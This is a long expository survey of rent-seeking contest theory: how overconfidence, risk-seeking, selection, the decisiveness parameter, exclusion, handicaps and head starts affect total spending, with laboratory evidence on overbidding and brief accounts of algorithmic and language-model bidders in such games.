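Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, drop the assumption that bidders know their true chances. Each bidder thinks that its own bid is a times as effective as it really is, with a above 1, and judges its rivals correctly. In a lottery contest, a bidder who bids b against rival bids that add up to B believes that it will win with probability

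a × b / (a × b + B)

The bidders know that their rivals are overconfident, but each thinks its own judgement is sound. Setting the slope of the perceived payoff to zero when all bids are equal gives

D = a × n(n − 1) / (a + n − 1)²

| Number of bidders | D with correct beliefs | D if a = 1.5 | Value of a above which D exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | None |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.89 | None |
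| 5 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.47 | 1.01 |

With two bidders, overconfidence lowers spending, because each believes it is ahead and can save money. With many bidders, each still thinks it is more likely to lose than to win. Overconfidence then makes it overestimate how much an extra unit of money adds to its chances, so it bids more. Spending peaks at a = n − 1, where D = n/4, so average overspending requires at least five bidders. Beyond that point spending falls, and very large values of a bring D back below 1.

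The April 2025 version of the paper gives an example with six bidders and a = 1.5. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris calculate that each bidder believes its chance of winning is 0.231, when it is really one in six. If the prize is the 4 million licence, each firm bids 0.71 million. It expects a profit of about 0.21 million but loses about 0.04 million on average.

Given its beliefs, every firm in this example still prefers its bid to a bid of zero. The proof fails at the next step, which requires the chances of winning to sum to no more than 1. The six perceived chances sum to 1.38, so the firms' expected winnings add up to more than the prize. The proof still holds for bidders with correct beliefs, but the model changes that assumption.

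Overconfident bidders can also drive out bidders with correct beliefs. In a lottery contest, a bidder with correct beliefs takes part only if its rivals' bids total less than its value. A seventh firm that judged its chances correctly would therefore stay out of the contest above, where the other six spend 4.26 million. If even one firm with correct beliefs is active, total spending must be less than the prize. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris show that overconfidence also attracts entrants, because it makes the contest look more profitable.

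The result depends on what the bidders misjudge. Bidders who underestimate the cost of effort act as if the prize were larger, so even two of them can overspend if the error is large enough. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris consider mistakes about winning more realistic, and cite a 2020 study in which high-status lobbyists in Washington tended to overrate their success. The study supports assuming overconfidence, but it does not show whether the bias takes the form they model or is large enough to cause overspending. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris propose a laboratory test that would vary both confidence and the number of bidders.

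Other economists have assumed that people give too much weight to small probabilities. This bias can also lead to overspending on average in large contests, where each bidder has only a small chance of winning.

### Bidders who enjoy risk

A bidder who enjoys risk may knowingly accept a gamble that loses money on average, as many lottery ticket buyers do. Jindapon and Whaley used this idea in 2015 to explain excessive spending in contests.

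For example, suppose ten firms compete for the 4 million licence in a lottery contest, and each gets a utility of e^(x/4) from a gain of x million. Each would pay up to 0.63 million for a one-in-ten chance of the licence, compared with 0.4 million for a risk-neutral firm. In equilibrium each bids about 0.53 million, so the bids total 5.3 million, or 132% of the prize, and each firm loses 0.13 million on average.

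These firms have correct beliefs, and each prefers its gamble to staying out. The proof does not apply because they can prefer a gamble that loses money on average. With only two such firms, D would be 0.46, slightly less than for risk-neutral firms, so a taste for risk does not always increase spending.

### Evolutionary selection and prizes paid for by the losers

In *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018) replace rational choice with selection. Each bidder uses a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more than rival strategies survive. In a small population, a strategy can succeed by hurting rivals even if it reduces the bidder's own payoff.

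When one bidder wins, it gains v and deprives its n − 1 rivals of an average of v/(n − 1) each. Compared with its rivals, it is therefore better off by

v + v/(n − 1) = v × n/(n − 1)

Selection makes bidders act as if the prize were worth n/(n − 1) times its actual value v, so their bids exceed the usual equilibrium bids by the same factor. Total spending becomes r × v, which exceeds the prize when r is between 1 and n/(n − 1), the highest power the model allows.

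With two firms competing for the 4 million licence at r = 1.5, each bids 3 million and loses 1 million on average. A firm that bid zero would avoid the loss, but its rival would then gain 1 million. Because survival depends on relative payoffs, selection would remove the strategy of bidding zero, so the proof's comparison with a zero bid does not apply here.

With entry costs, the result holds for every power. Suppose that three firms compete for the licence at r = 0.75, and each must pay 1 million to enter. Gu and colleagues' formulas imply that all three enter and bid 1 million each, so they spend 6 million in total, including entry costs. If each firm cared only about its own payoff, it would sometimes stay out, and the expected total would be less than 4 million.

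Rational bidders who care only about money can behave in the same way if the losers have to pay for the prize. Gu and colleagues cite this result from Leininger's earlier work and give the example of welfare policies financed by taxing the losers. If two groups compete over which one pays the other 4 million, each is 8 million better off winning than losing. At r = 1.5 each group spends 3 million, so together they spend 6 million, which is more than the transfer but less than the 8 million at stake for each. Neither can avoid a loss by staying out, because it would then have to pay the 4 million.

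## Which power should an organiser choose?

The best power, r, depends on what the organiser wants. When two bidders value the prize at 2 and 1, total bids are highest at r ≈ 1.38, but the stronger bidder wins most often at any power of 2 or more. A lower power keeps weak bidders in the contest. An organiser who only wants to prevent spending can set r to zero, which makes the choice of winner random.

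Some organisers set the power directly, for example by holding a raffle. Others change it through the rules or the quality of the judging. Sahm's examples are the size of a jury and the larger balls that table tennis adopted in 2000, which slowed the game and reduced the role of luck.

### Comparing the aims

The formulas for two unequal bidders give the following results for values of 2 and 1:

| Power r | Total bids | Stronger bidder's chance of winning | Chance that the weaker bidder takes part | Winner's average value minus total bids |
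|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.38 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 1.6 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 2 or more | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Total bids peak at the highest power at which both bidders always take part. The highest-bid-wins auction, the most decisive contest, raises about 10% less. Above r = 2, a higher power changes neither average spending nor the stronger bidder's chance of winning, so an organiser who cares only about these two outcomes gains nothing from more precise judging.

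More precise judging can still raise the winner's bid, which matters if the organiser uses only the winning entry, as in a design competition. Sahm concludes that the winner's bid is also highest at a power where both bidders make fixed bids. But Sahm's formula multiplies each bidder's chance of winning by its average bid, which understates the winner's bid because the weaker bidder never wins when it bids zero. At r = 2 both bidders bid 0.5 whenever they take part, so the winner's bid is always 0.5, compared with an average of 0.48 at r = 1.38 and 0.58 in the highest-bid-wins auction.

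If all the bids are waste, the last column of the table measures what the contest is worth to the bidders as a group. A random draw does better than any power in the table, because it involves no bids and the winner's average value is 1.5. The highest-bid-wins auction leaves the bidders with v1 − v2 in total, which beats a random draw only if v1 is more than three times v2.

An organiser who wants every bidder to take part should choose a power below 1, but this also rewards bidders for splitting their bids among several identities.

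Many organisers have more than one aim. A political party holding a primary wants a strong candidate but also wants to save money for the main election. If the candidates' values are 2 and 1, the party should avoid powers between about 1.18 and 2, since r = 2 gives the stronger candidate a better chance of winning and leads to less spending than any power in that range. The organiser of a qualifying tournament wants the best athlete and as much effort as possible, so it should choose a power between 1.38 and 2.

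Mixing two rules can work better than changing the power. In Amegashie's contest, if a precise judge decides 5% of the time and a lottery decides the rest, total bids are 0.63 and the stronger bidder wins 68% of the time. The bidders spend less than under either rule alone, and the stronger one wins slightly more often than under the lottery alone.

### Why a decisive contest raises less money

A higher power has two opposite effects on bids. It makes each extra unit of money shift the odds further, which encourages bidding. But it also makes the stronger bidder's lead safer, and extra money adds little to a chance that is already close to 0 or 1. While both bidders make fixed bids,

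total bids = (v1 + v2) × r × p(1 − p)

where p is the stronger bidder's chance of winning. As r rises from 1 to 1.38, p(1 − p) falls only from 0.22 to 0.20, so total bids go up.

Above r = 1.38 the weaker bidder sometimes stays out, which gives the stronger bidder less reason to bid. The stronger bidder's average bid falls from 0.55 to 0.50, and the weaker bidder's from 0.28 to 0.25.

From this point on, the weaker bidder breaks even, so it spends its chance of winning times its value. The stronger bidder spends the same fraction of its own value. Therefore

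total bids = (v1 + v2) × (the weaker bidder's chance of winning)

When the bidders' values are 2 and 1, each percentage point that a higher power adds to the stronger bidder's chance of winning reduces the total bids the organiser receives by 0.03.

Economists call the loss of effort in unequal contests the discouragement effect, and often use it to argue for making contestants more equal. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that the effect has no robust theoretical foundation in single-round contests. They divide the standard models into two classes, and in one of them differences between contestants can either raise or lower total effort. The effect of the power on two bidders under the power formula may therefore not hold in other kinds of contest.

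### The best power as inequality grows

Nti (2004) found the power that maximises total bids among those at which both bidders make fixed bids. Wang (*The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests*, 2010) found that the best power falls as the bidders' abilities grow further apart. Sahm combined these results with Ewerhart's proof that the equilibrium is unique, and showed that the power Nti found yields higher total bids than any other.

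To find the best power, let u = (v2/v1)^r, which is the odds of the weaker bidder winning. Setting the slope of total bids to zero gives

1 + u + (1 − u) × ln(u) = 0

The solution is u ≈ 0.214. If the bidders are unequal enough, the organiser should therefore choose the power at which the stronger one wins about 82% of the time:

r ≈ 1.543 / ln(v1/v2)

This formula applies when v1 is at least 3.57 times v2. If the values are closer, the weaker bidder starts to stay out before the odds become so uneven, and the best power is the highest one at which it always takes part. For a weaker bidder with a value of 1, the results are:

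| Stronger bidder's value | Best power | Total bids at the best power | Total bids in the lottery contest | Total bids when the highest bid wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.69 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 1.07 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

An organiser who can choose only between the lottery and the highest-bid-wins auction raises more from the auction if v1 is less than about 2.41 times v2. Otherwise the lottery raises more.

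### Excluding the strongest bidder

If the highest bid always wins, the organiser can sometimes raise more money by excluding the strongest bidder. *Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) presents this result, known as the exclusion principle, and applies it to a politician collecting money from lobbyists.

Suppose that three lobbyists value a favour at 10, 4 and 4. Total bids are highest when only one of the weaker lobbyists is active, and even then they average only

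(4/2) × (1 + 4/10) = 2.8

Without the strongest lobbyist, the other two compete as equals and together spend 4 on average. The politician gains at least 1.2 from the exclusion, but the winner values the favour at only 4. When all three lobbyists are allowed to compete and one of the weaker ones is inactive, the winner's average value is 8.8.

Excluding the strongest bidder raises revenue only if the remaining bidders have similar values. If the third lobbyist's value were 3 instead of 4, the two weaker lobbyists would spend about 2.63 on their own, less than the 2.8 that the politician could collect by letting everyone bid. The third value has to be above about 3.14 for exclusion to raise revenue.

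Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that the exclusion principle does not hold in the lottery contest. With values of 10, 4 and 4, all three lobbyists take part and bid 3.33 in total, and excluding the strongest lowers the total to 2. If an active bidder leaves, the remaining bidders' chances of winning at the old threshold v* add up to less than 1, so v* has to fall. The total of the bids equals v*, so it falls too.

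Bid caps also affect total spending differently under the two rules. Che and Gale found in 1998 that a cap can raise total spending when the highest bid wins. With values of 2 and 1 and a cap of 0.49, both bidders bid the maximum and spend a total of 0.98, compared with 0.75 without a cap. The cap prevents the stronger bidder from outbidding its rival, so the rival no longer stays out. Fang shows that a cap cannot raise total spending in this way in the lottery contest.

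### Handicaps and head starts

Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, object that exclusion benefits the politician only because he has to give the prize to the highest bidder. They propose a rule under which the strongest bidder wins only if its bid exceeds every other bid by a set margin, which is the same as giving its rivals a head start.

For the lobbyists with values of 10 and 4, the margin should be just under 6, the difference between their values. The strongest lobbyist then adds this margin to whatever it would otherwise have bid, and its rival bids as before. Total bids rise from 2.8 to 8.8, more than twice what exclusion raises. The strongest lobbyist still wins 80% of the time but loses almost all of its profit.

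Under this rule, excluding the strongest bidder never increases the politician's revenue, but excluding the second-strongest can. If the lobbyists' values are 10, 4 and 1, the politician can raise about 9.55 by admitting only those with values of 10 and 1 and setting a margin of nearly 9.

*Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests* (Franke, Leininger and Wasser, 2016) compares head starts, which add to a bidder's bid, with handicaps, which multiply it by a constant. The University of Michigan once gave minority applicants a head start of 20 points out of 150. California uses a handicap, giving small firms a 5% discount on their bids for highway contracts. A Canadian research programme uses both, giving researchers with excellent records a head start and putting more weight on the proposals of junior scientists.

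For two bidders with values of 2 and 1, the highest average totals that an organiser can raise are:

| Rule | Equal treatment | Best handicap | Best head start | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bid wins | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Lottery contest | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The best handicap doubles the weaker bidder's bids, which makes the contest even. When the highest bid wins, this doubles total spending, but the stronger bidder wins only half the time. The best head start raises more than the handicap and leaves the stronger bidder's chance of winning at 75%. With both instruments, the organiser can demand a bid of 2, the stronger bidder's full value, and give the prize to the rival if the stronger bidder refuses. The stronger bidder therefore pays 2 and always wins. Gale and Stegeman point out that this looks like a bribe, since only one lobbyist pays.

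Head starts do not help the organiser in the lottery contest because the bidder who receives one bids less. With a head start of 0.1, the weaker bidder cuts its bid from 0.22 to 0.12, and nothing else changes. A handicap works better because it makes the contest closer. With more than two bidders, it can also attract bidders who would otherwise stay out.

Franke and colleagues prove that an organiser who uses any of these instruments optimally raises more from the highest-bid-wins auction than from the lottery contest. Ewerhart similarly finds that, with two bidders, an organiser who can set the best handicap always prefers a higher power. For example, if doubling the weaker bidder's bids makes the contest even, total bids are 0.75 × r up to r = 2, where they reach 1.5. A low power is therefore mainly useful to an organiser who has to treat all bidders alike.

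### Large contests with many prizes

In a research funding round or university admissions, thousands of applicants may compete for many identical prizes. Azrieli and Chambers study the case in which an applicant's performance is its effort plus random noise, and the best performers win. If the applicants are identical and a fraction k of them win a prize worth V, each chooses the effort at which

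marginal cost of effort = V × (density of the noise at the winning cutoff)

The density measures how many applicants are close to the cutoff, where a little more effort can change the result. More precise judging generally raises this density, so applicants work harder.

The organiser can also choose how many prizes to give from a fixed budget. If the noise is symmetric, rewarding more than half the applicants is never the best way to encourage effort. With normally distributed noise, fewer and larger prizes always produce more effort. But if extreme luck is common, giving very few prizes mostly rewards luck rather than effort. For Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom, where extremes are very common, the formula of Azrieli and Chambers implies that about 37% of applicants should win.

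*Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) lets the organiser choose the win rule itself. When the organiser can observe effort perfectly and wants to maximise total effort, the best rule sets a minimum standard and draws the winners at random from everyone who meets it.

For example, suppose that a prize is worth 1, a quarter of the applicants can win and an effort of x costs x². If the best performers win, competition drives a quarter of the applicants to an effort of 1 while the rest do nothing, so average effort is 0.25. If the organiser instead sets a standard of 0.5 and holds a lottery among those who meet it, everyone can meet it at a cost of 0.25, which is what a one-in-four chance of the prize is worth. Average effort doubles to 0.5. The lottery produces more effort because each further unit of effort costs more than the last, so a given total cost yields more effort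 when everyone makes a moderate effort than when a few make an extreme one.

The lottery remains the best rule when the judging is slightly noisy. When the judging is very noisy, applicants already have weak incentives and a lottery would weaken them further, so the organiser should reward the best performers. Funding bodies such as the British Academy, by contrast, use lotteries to choose between proposals that reviewers cannot rank. Valvassori Bolgè's result is compatible with this practice, since a funder may care more about fairness or the cost of reviewing than about total effort.

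### What the organiser must know

An organiser needs to know only the ratio of two bidders' values to choose the best power, not which bidder is stronger, because the power formula treats them alike. The loss from a wrong estimate can be moderate. For example, if the organiser sets r = 1.38 because it believes the values are 2 and 1, but they are really 5 and 1, total bids are 0.67 instead of the best possible 0.83.

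Handicaps, head starts and exclusion also require the organiser to know who is strongest. In the highest-bid-wins auction with values of 2 and 1, an organiser who doubles the stronger bidder's bids by mistake reduces total bids from 0.75 to 0.375. The best margin depends on the two highest values, while whether to exclude someone depends on at least the three highest.

Instruments that raise more money when the organiser is right can also lose more from a mistake. In the same auction, an organiser that sets a margin of 1.2 instead of 1 still raises 1.44. But if it combines both instruments and demands 2.2 from a bidder whose value is 2, the bidder refuses and the organiser raises nothing.

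An organiser who cannot tell the bidders apart has little reason to exclude any of them. *A note on the Exclusion Principle* shows that exclusion does not benefit the organiser if they know only that the bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution, provided the distribution meets a standard regularity condition. This is true even if the bidders know one another's values.

The bidders must also believe that the organiser will follow the rule it announces. Gale and Stegeman assume that the politician does not care who wins and so has no reason to break the rule. An organiser who wants the strongest bidder to win may be tempted to ignore a handicap or a draw once the bids are in, and bidders who expect this will not bid as the formulas predict.

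## Do real bidders behave as the theory predicts?

In laboratory lottery contests, people usually bid well above the equilibrium. When the highest bid wins and only two people compete, average bids are close to the prediction, though few individuals randomise as the theory predicts. Changes in the rules mostly move bids in the predicted direction.

Most of the evidence comes from laboratories because real contests seldom reveal the bids. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, points out that field data usually show a contestant's performance, which mixes effort with ability and luck. People also choose which contests to enter. In the laboratory, an experimenter can set the prize and the rule for winning, and record every bid.

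### The first experiments

In Millner and Pratt's 1989 experiment, pairs of subjects competed for a prize of $8. At r = 1 they spent 56% of the prize, compared with a predicted 50%. At r = 3 they spent 84%. Millner and Pratt compared this with a mistaken prediction of 150%, which made the theory appear to fail badly.

Baye and colleagues corrected the mistaken benchmark in 1994. Subjects could bid in steps of 10 cents, so the prize was worth Q = 80 steps. With the lower bound of 1 − 2/Q for whole-number bids, the correct prediction for total spending is between 97.5% and 100% of the prize's value. This correction reduced the gap between predicted and actual spending from 66 percentage points to about 15. In equilibrium each subject would have made an average profit of at most 10 cents, but subjects actually made about 64 cents each. Compared with equilibrium, they spent slightly too much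 at r = 1 and too little at r = 3.

The remaining gap is hard to interpret because the theory assumes that both bidders choose once, at the same time, while Millner and Pratt let subjects add to their spending over a set period. A bidder who can respond to a rival's spending has less reason to randomise and may stop early when the rival is far ahead.

Shogren and Baik (1991) repeated the r = 1 case in *Reexamining Efficient Rent-Seeking in Laboratory Markets* and gave subjects a table of the expected payoff from every combination of bids. The subjects behaved as the theory predicts. Shogren and Baik left out r = 3 because they believed it had no equilibrium, but Baye and colleagues later proved that it does.

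Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998), in *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking*, doubted this result too. Shogren and Baik had only ten pairs, and each subject faced the same opponent repeatedly. Such pairs can learn to keep their bids low, which could have hidden a tendency to overbid.

### The lottery and the highest-bid-wins auction compared

Potters and colleagues designed a cleaner test of the two extreme powers. Each of 116 students in Amsterdam played 30 rounds under one of the rules, with a new randomly chosen opponent each time. In every round they received 15 points and could spend any whole number of them to try to win a prize of 13 points. They also had a table of expected payoffs.

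With these whole-number bids, both players bid 3 in the equilibrium of the lottery contest. When the highest bid wins, each player in equilibrium bids a whole number chosen at random from 0 to 12, with equal probability.

| Measure | Lottery, predicted | Lottery, all rounds | Lottery, last 10 rounds | Highest bid wins, predicted | Highest bid wins, all rounds | Highest bid wins, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
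| Average bid | 3 | 5.05 | 4.50 | 6 | 5.96 | 5.87 |
| Standard deviation of bids | 0 | 3.30 | 2.84 | 3.74 | 3.78 | 3.89 |
| D | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Share of plays in which total bids exceeded the prize | 0 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Average bids in the highest-bid-wins auction were very close to the theory's predictions. In the lottery, subjects bid 68% more than predicted, and still 50% more in the last ten rounds. They nevertheless spent significantly less in the lottery than in the highest-bid-wins auction, as the theory predicts.

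Bidders had little incentive to avoid overbidding. Against a rival who bids 3 in the lottery, raising a bid from 3 to 5 lowers the bidder's own expected payoff by only 0.4 points, worth 2 Dutch cents, but lowers the rival's by 1.6 points. Small individual errors can therefore add up to a large loss for the group.

Overbidding is common in lottery contests. Sheremeta reports that average bids across 30 such experiments were 72% above the prediction, and that almost 80% of participants in a typical experiment bid too much. An excess of 72% would raise D from 0.50 to 0.86 with two bidders and from 0.67 to 1.15 with three. In the three-bidder case, the average bidder would do better by staying out. Subjects in some of these experiments did lose money on average.

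Larger groups also overbid when the highest bid wins. In contests with four bidders, Davis and Reilly (1998) found that spending was well above the equilibrium in both the lottery and the highest-bid-wins auction, and higher in the auction. Experienced subjects behaved much like new ones. Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006) found persistent overbidding in auctions with four to twelve bidders.

Potters and colleagues criticise Davis and Reilly's design because the subjects had limited cash and because an auction with four bidders has many equilibria. Neither objection explains why average spending exceeded the prize, since a bidder with limited cash can still bid zero and all of those equilibria have the same expected total spending. Their stronger objection is that Davis and Reilly ran these contests in the same sessions as others, so earlier play may have affected the bids.

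The theory does better at predicting the direction of changes. Sheremeta's review finds that total bids rise with the prize and with the number of contestants, and that weaker contestants bid less against stronger ones. People also bid less when luck matters more to the result, which is the main prediction about the power r. The comparisons by Potters and colleagues and by Davis and Reilly use only r = 1 and the highest-bid-wins auction, so they do not test whether bidders at a finite power above 2 choose from a list of separate amounts, as Ewerhart's equilibrium requires.

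### Averages and individual bids

Bids can match the predicted average without following the predicted distribution. In the Amsterdam auctions, bids had almost exactly the predicted mean and standard deviation, but a statistical test rejected the predicted even spread between 0 and 12, both overall and for 43 of the 50 subjects individually.

The individual result alone would not contradict the equilibrium. Opponents changed every round, so even if each subject had always bid one favourite number, rivals would have faced the predicted distribution as long as the favourites were evenly spread across the group. But the group's bids were not evenly spread either. The most common bid was 10 over all rounds and 1 over the last ten rounds.

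In an experiment at the University of St. Gallen, 52 first-year students competed in groups of two or three for a prize of 100, which went to the highest bidder. When the groups stayed together and could see all their past bids, the average bid was 42.0 with two bidders and 36.9 with three, compared with predictions of 50 and 33.3. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the students mostly bid close to zero or close to 100. With two bidders, the standard deviation of bids was 40, well above the predicted 28.9.

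These students changed their bids from one round to the next about 90% of the time, and three quarters of them made bids that spanned at least 90 points over ten rounds. They were randomising, but not with the probabilities that would make their rivals indifferent between bids. For example, if a rival bids almost nothing 40% of the time, a bid of 10 gains about 40 on average, for a profit of 30, whereas in equilibrium no bid would make a profit on average.

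Prospect theory offers one explanation for the two clusters. It holds that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. A low bidder risks little, while a high bidder could lose a lot but has a better chance of winning. However, the theory fits the data only if the students minded losses slightly less than they enjoyed equal gains, and most experiments on risky choices find the reverse. The students may have enjoyed winning for its own sake.

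Individual departures from the theory are easier to see in lottery contests, because the equilibrium is a single bid. The most common bid in Amsterdam was the predicted 3, and bids became more concentrated around it over time. But some subjects bid as much as 15, although a bid of 13 or more can never make a profit.

Based on these subjects' written remarks, Potters and colleagues thought there were three types: people who reasoned about the game, people who were confused and bid more or less at random, and people who adjusted to earlier results. The average behavior of such a mixed group may not match that of any individual subject.

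### Why do people overbid?

Sheremeta groups the main explanations under a taste for winning, a concern with doing better than others, limited rationality, and errors of judgement. Each can raise bids in a lottery contest, but they predict different responses to changes in the win rule or the number of bidders, so experiments can help separate them.

In 1991, Millner and Pratt proposed a different cause, risk aversion. Potters and colleagues reject this explanation because risk-averse bidders would also have spent less than predicted when the highest bid won, and their subjects did not.

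Bidders who value winning itself at w will bid for a prize worth v as if it were worth v + w. Sheremeta tested this in 2010 by having the same people compete first for money and then for no prize. Those who bid even when there was no prize also bid more than the others when there was money to win. This supports the idea that some people value winning itself, although people who misunderstood the rules might also bid too much in both contests.

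In *Contests with sequential moves* (2024), three players competed in a lottery contest for a prize of 240. The equilibrium bid is 53, but subjects bid about 80 each even in the last five rounds, so together they spent almost exactly the value of the prize. A taste for winning could explain this only if winning were worth an extra 120, or half the prize. The paper also studied contests in which players moved one after another. If everyone had the same taste for winning, all the predicted bids would rise by the same proportion, so this cannot explain why players in some positions overbid more than others. Giving each position its own taste for winning would fit the data, but the paper calls this "too cheap an explanation".

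An extra reward for winning also doesn't easily explain the Amsterdam results. It should increase spending in the same proportion under both rules, but the Amsterdam subjects overbid only in the lottery.

Spite, the wish to do better than a rival, has the same effect as doubling the prize when there are two bidders. Spending should therefore have doubled under both rules in Amsterdam, but it did not. The effect should also shrink as the group grows, raising spending by only 9% with twelve bidders. In highest-bid-wins auctions, however, bidders overbid little or not at all against one rival and persistently in larger groups.

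A weaker form of spite may still contribute to overspending. Gu and colleagues cite an experiment by Herrmann and Orzen in which spite explained subjects' spending better than fairness or reciprocity did. They also cite Mago and colleagues, whose model combines a concern for relative payoffs with a taste for winning and accounts for much of the overspending in their laboratory.

**Misjudged probabilities.** Experimenters can test the role of chance by dividing the prize in proportion to the bids instead of drawing a winner. Risk-neutral bidders should bid the same either way. In a 2014 experiment by Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy, summarised by Gu and colleagues, average bids were closer to the equilibrium when subjects shared the prize.

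Difficulty calculating the equilibrium would have affected subjects equally under both rules, so the result suggests that the draw itself encourages overbidding. But removing the draw also removes the single winner, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of misjudged probabilities from that of a desire to win. Simple overconfidence is an unlikely cause with only two bidders, because in Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's model it makes them spend less.

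**Mistakes.** Random errors explain the contrast in Amsterdam best. In the lottery, the equilibrium bid of 3 is near the bottom of the range, so someone choosing at random will usually bid too much. In the highest-bid-wins auction, the predicted average of 6 is in the middle of the range from 0 to 12, so random choices leave the average unchanged. Random errors can also explain why larger groups overbid in highest-bid-wins auctions. With ten equal bidders, the average equilibrium bid is a tenth of the prize, and most random bids would be higher.

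The errors would have to be very common, however. If some bids in the Amsterdam lottery were uniformly random between 0 and 12 and the rest were 3, about two thirds of all bids would have to be random to produce the observed average. Even in the last ten rounds, half the bids would have to be random. Such errors also cannot produce the clusters of very low and very high bids in St. Gallen.

Sheremeta later compared several explanations in a single eight-part experiment. All of them had some support, but impulsiveness appeared to matter most. The experiment measured it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have obvious but wrong answers. People who gave those answers tended to bid more. This correlation across individuals does not show whether making people stop and think would lower their bids.

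### When bidders can respond to each other

Many real contestants see what their rivals are doing and can spend more in response. The effect on spending varies greatly between experiments.

Vogt, Weimann and Yang (2002), in *Efficient rent-seeking in experiment*, studied an open-ended contest and found that people learned to spend little. The result held across group sizes and degrees of competitiveness. Vogt and colleagues suggest it may explain Tullock's puzzle of low spending on lobbying.

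*Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) had bidders bid in two stages and varied what they learned between stages. Average total bids were similar in all versions, as the theory predicts. However, about 10% of total bids were larger than the prize, which should never happen in equilibrium. Bids of zero were also more common than predicted. Some bidders may have kept going because of what they had already spent, while others may have given up.

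Escalation is a greater danger in a live auction. For *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) recruited 1,395 people for two-bidder auctions. Each pair played 30 rounds, each for a prize of 100 points. They raised their bids in steps of 5, and winner and loser both paid their final bids. Suppose one has bid 100 and the other 95. The lower bidder loses 95 by stopping, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The rival then faces the same choice.

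The median pair had an average closing price of 50 points. But 14% of pairs averaged more than 100 points, and nearly 4% averaged 200 or more. These prices understate total spending because they include only the winner's bid, and the loser also pays.

Some bidders faced another person and others faced a computer program. Ferraz and Houf separately varied what they told bidders about the opponent, without deceiving them. With the actual opponent held fixed, mentioning that it was or might be human raised the median price by 6.7 points, while mentioning a machine trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8 points. Calling the opponent simply "an AI" had no detectable effect.

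These descriptions mainly affected how often people raised their own bids when already ahead, and had little effect on how often they answered a rival's bid. This might reflect a wish to beat another person, but a description can also change what a bidder expects the opponent to do, and so which bid seems most profitable.

### Software bidders

The programs in Ferraz and Houf's auctions had learned from about 104,000 actions by human pairs. One imitated typical play, and the other gave more weight to choices that had worked well. Prices were about 9 points lower against either program than against a person. Yet both bidders finished with a profit in only 5% of human-program pairs, compared with 15% of human pairs. Some human pairs took turns winning at low prices. Few pairs in the training data had done this, and Ferraz and Houf think that is why the programs didn't learn to do it.

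In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro, a large language model, bid for a resource that was divided in proportion to the bids. Each copy's payoff was its value for the resource times its share, minus its bid. This is the same as the expected payoff in a lottery contest, but the copies shared the resource, so there was no draw and no single winner.

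The models' behaviour depended on the instructions. When the prompt gave the payoff formula and told each model to maximise its profit in the current round only, repeated play converged to the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximise profit over many rounds, the models changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. When the prompt did not say how long the game would last, play was unstable and varied between models.

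Another prompt contained an explanation that everyone would profit if all bidders lowered their bids, and advice to start with a low bid, match a rival who did the same and punish one who did not. With this prompt, two models that each valued the whole resource at 2 moved away from the equilibrium bids of 0.5 towards much lower ones. Each earns 0.9 when both bid 0.1, compared with 0.5 when both bid 0.5. The low bids are not an equilibrium of the one-round game, because either model could earn about 1.2 by raising its bid to 0.35 while its rival stayed at 0.1.

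Yao and colleagues conclude that language models tend to cooperate when they have the opportunity. But the prompt in the bidding game recommended cooperation and described how to achieve it, so the result shows that the models could follow this strategy, not that they would have chosen it themselves.

Cooperation also broke down in larger groups when the models could see only the sum of the bids. They then bid erratically, although the sum of its rivals' bids is all a bidder needs to calculate its best bid in a single round. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a concern with fairness, which requires comparing individual bids. Cooperation is also harder to sustain when bidders cannot tell which rival has broken an agreement to bid low.

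These experiments had no human bidders for comparison. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed fifteen studies that compared language models with people in strategic games and found none on Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. In the games studied, the models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. No study has tested whether they would also overbid less than people in a lottery with a single winner.

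## What happens when every bidder does the work and costs are private?

In a design competition, each entrant bids by producing a design, and the client pays for only one. Crowdsourcing sites such as Topcoder, where programmers compete to solve a client's problem, use the same format. Entrants seldom know how able their rivals are, but most of the models so far assume that they do.

If each bidder knows only its own value and the highest bid wins, bidders no longer need to randomise. When their values are drawn from the same continuous distribution, the most able bidder always wins, and the bids total, on average, what an ordinary auction would raise. But if the client can use only the best entry, nearly half of the bidders' work can be wasted.

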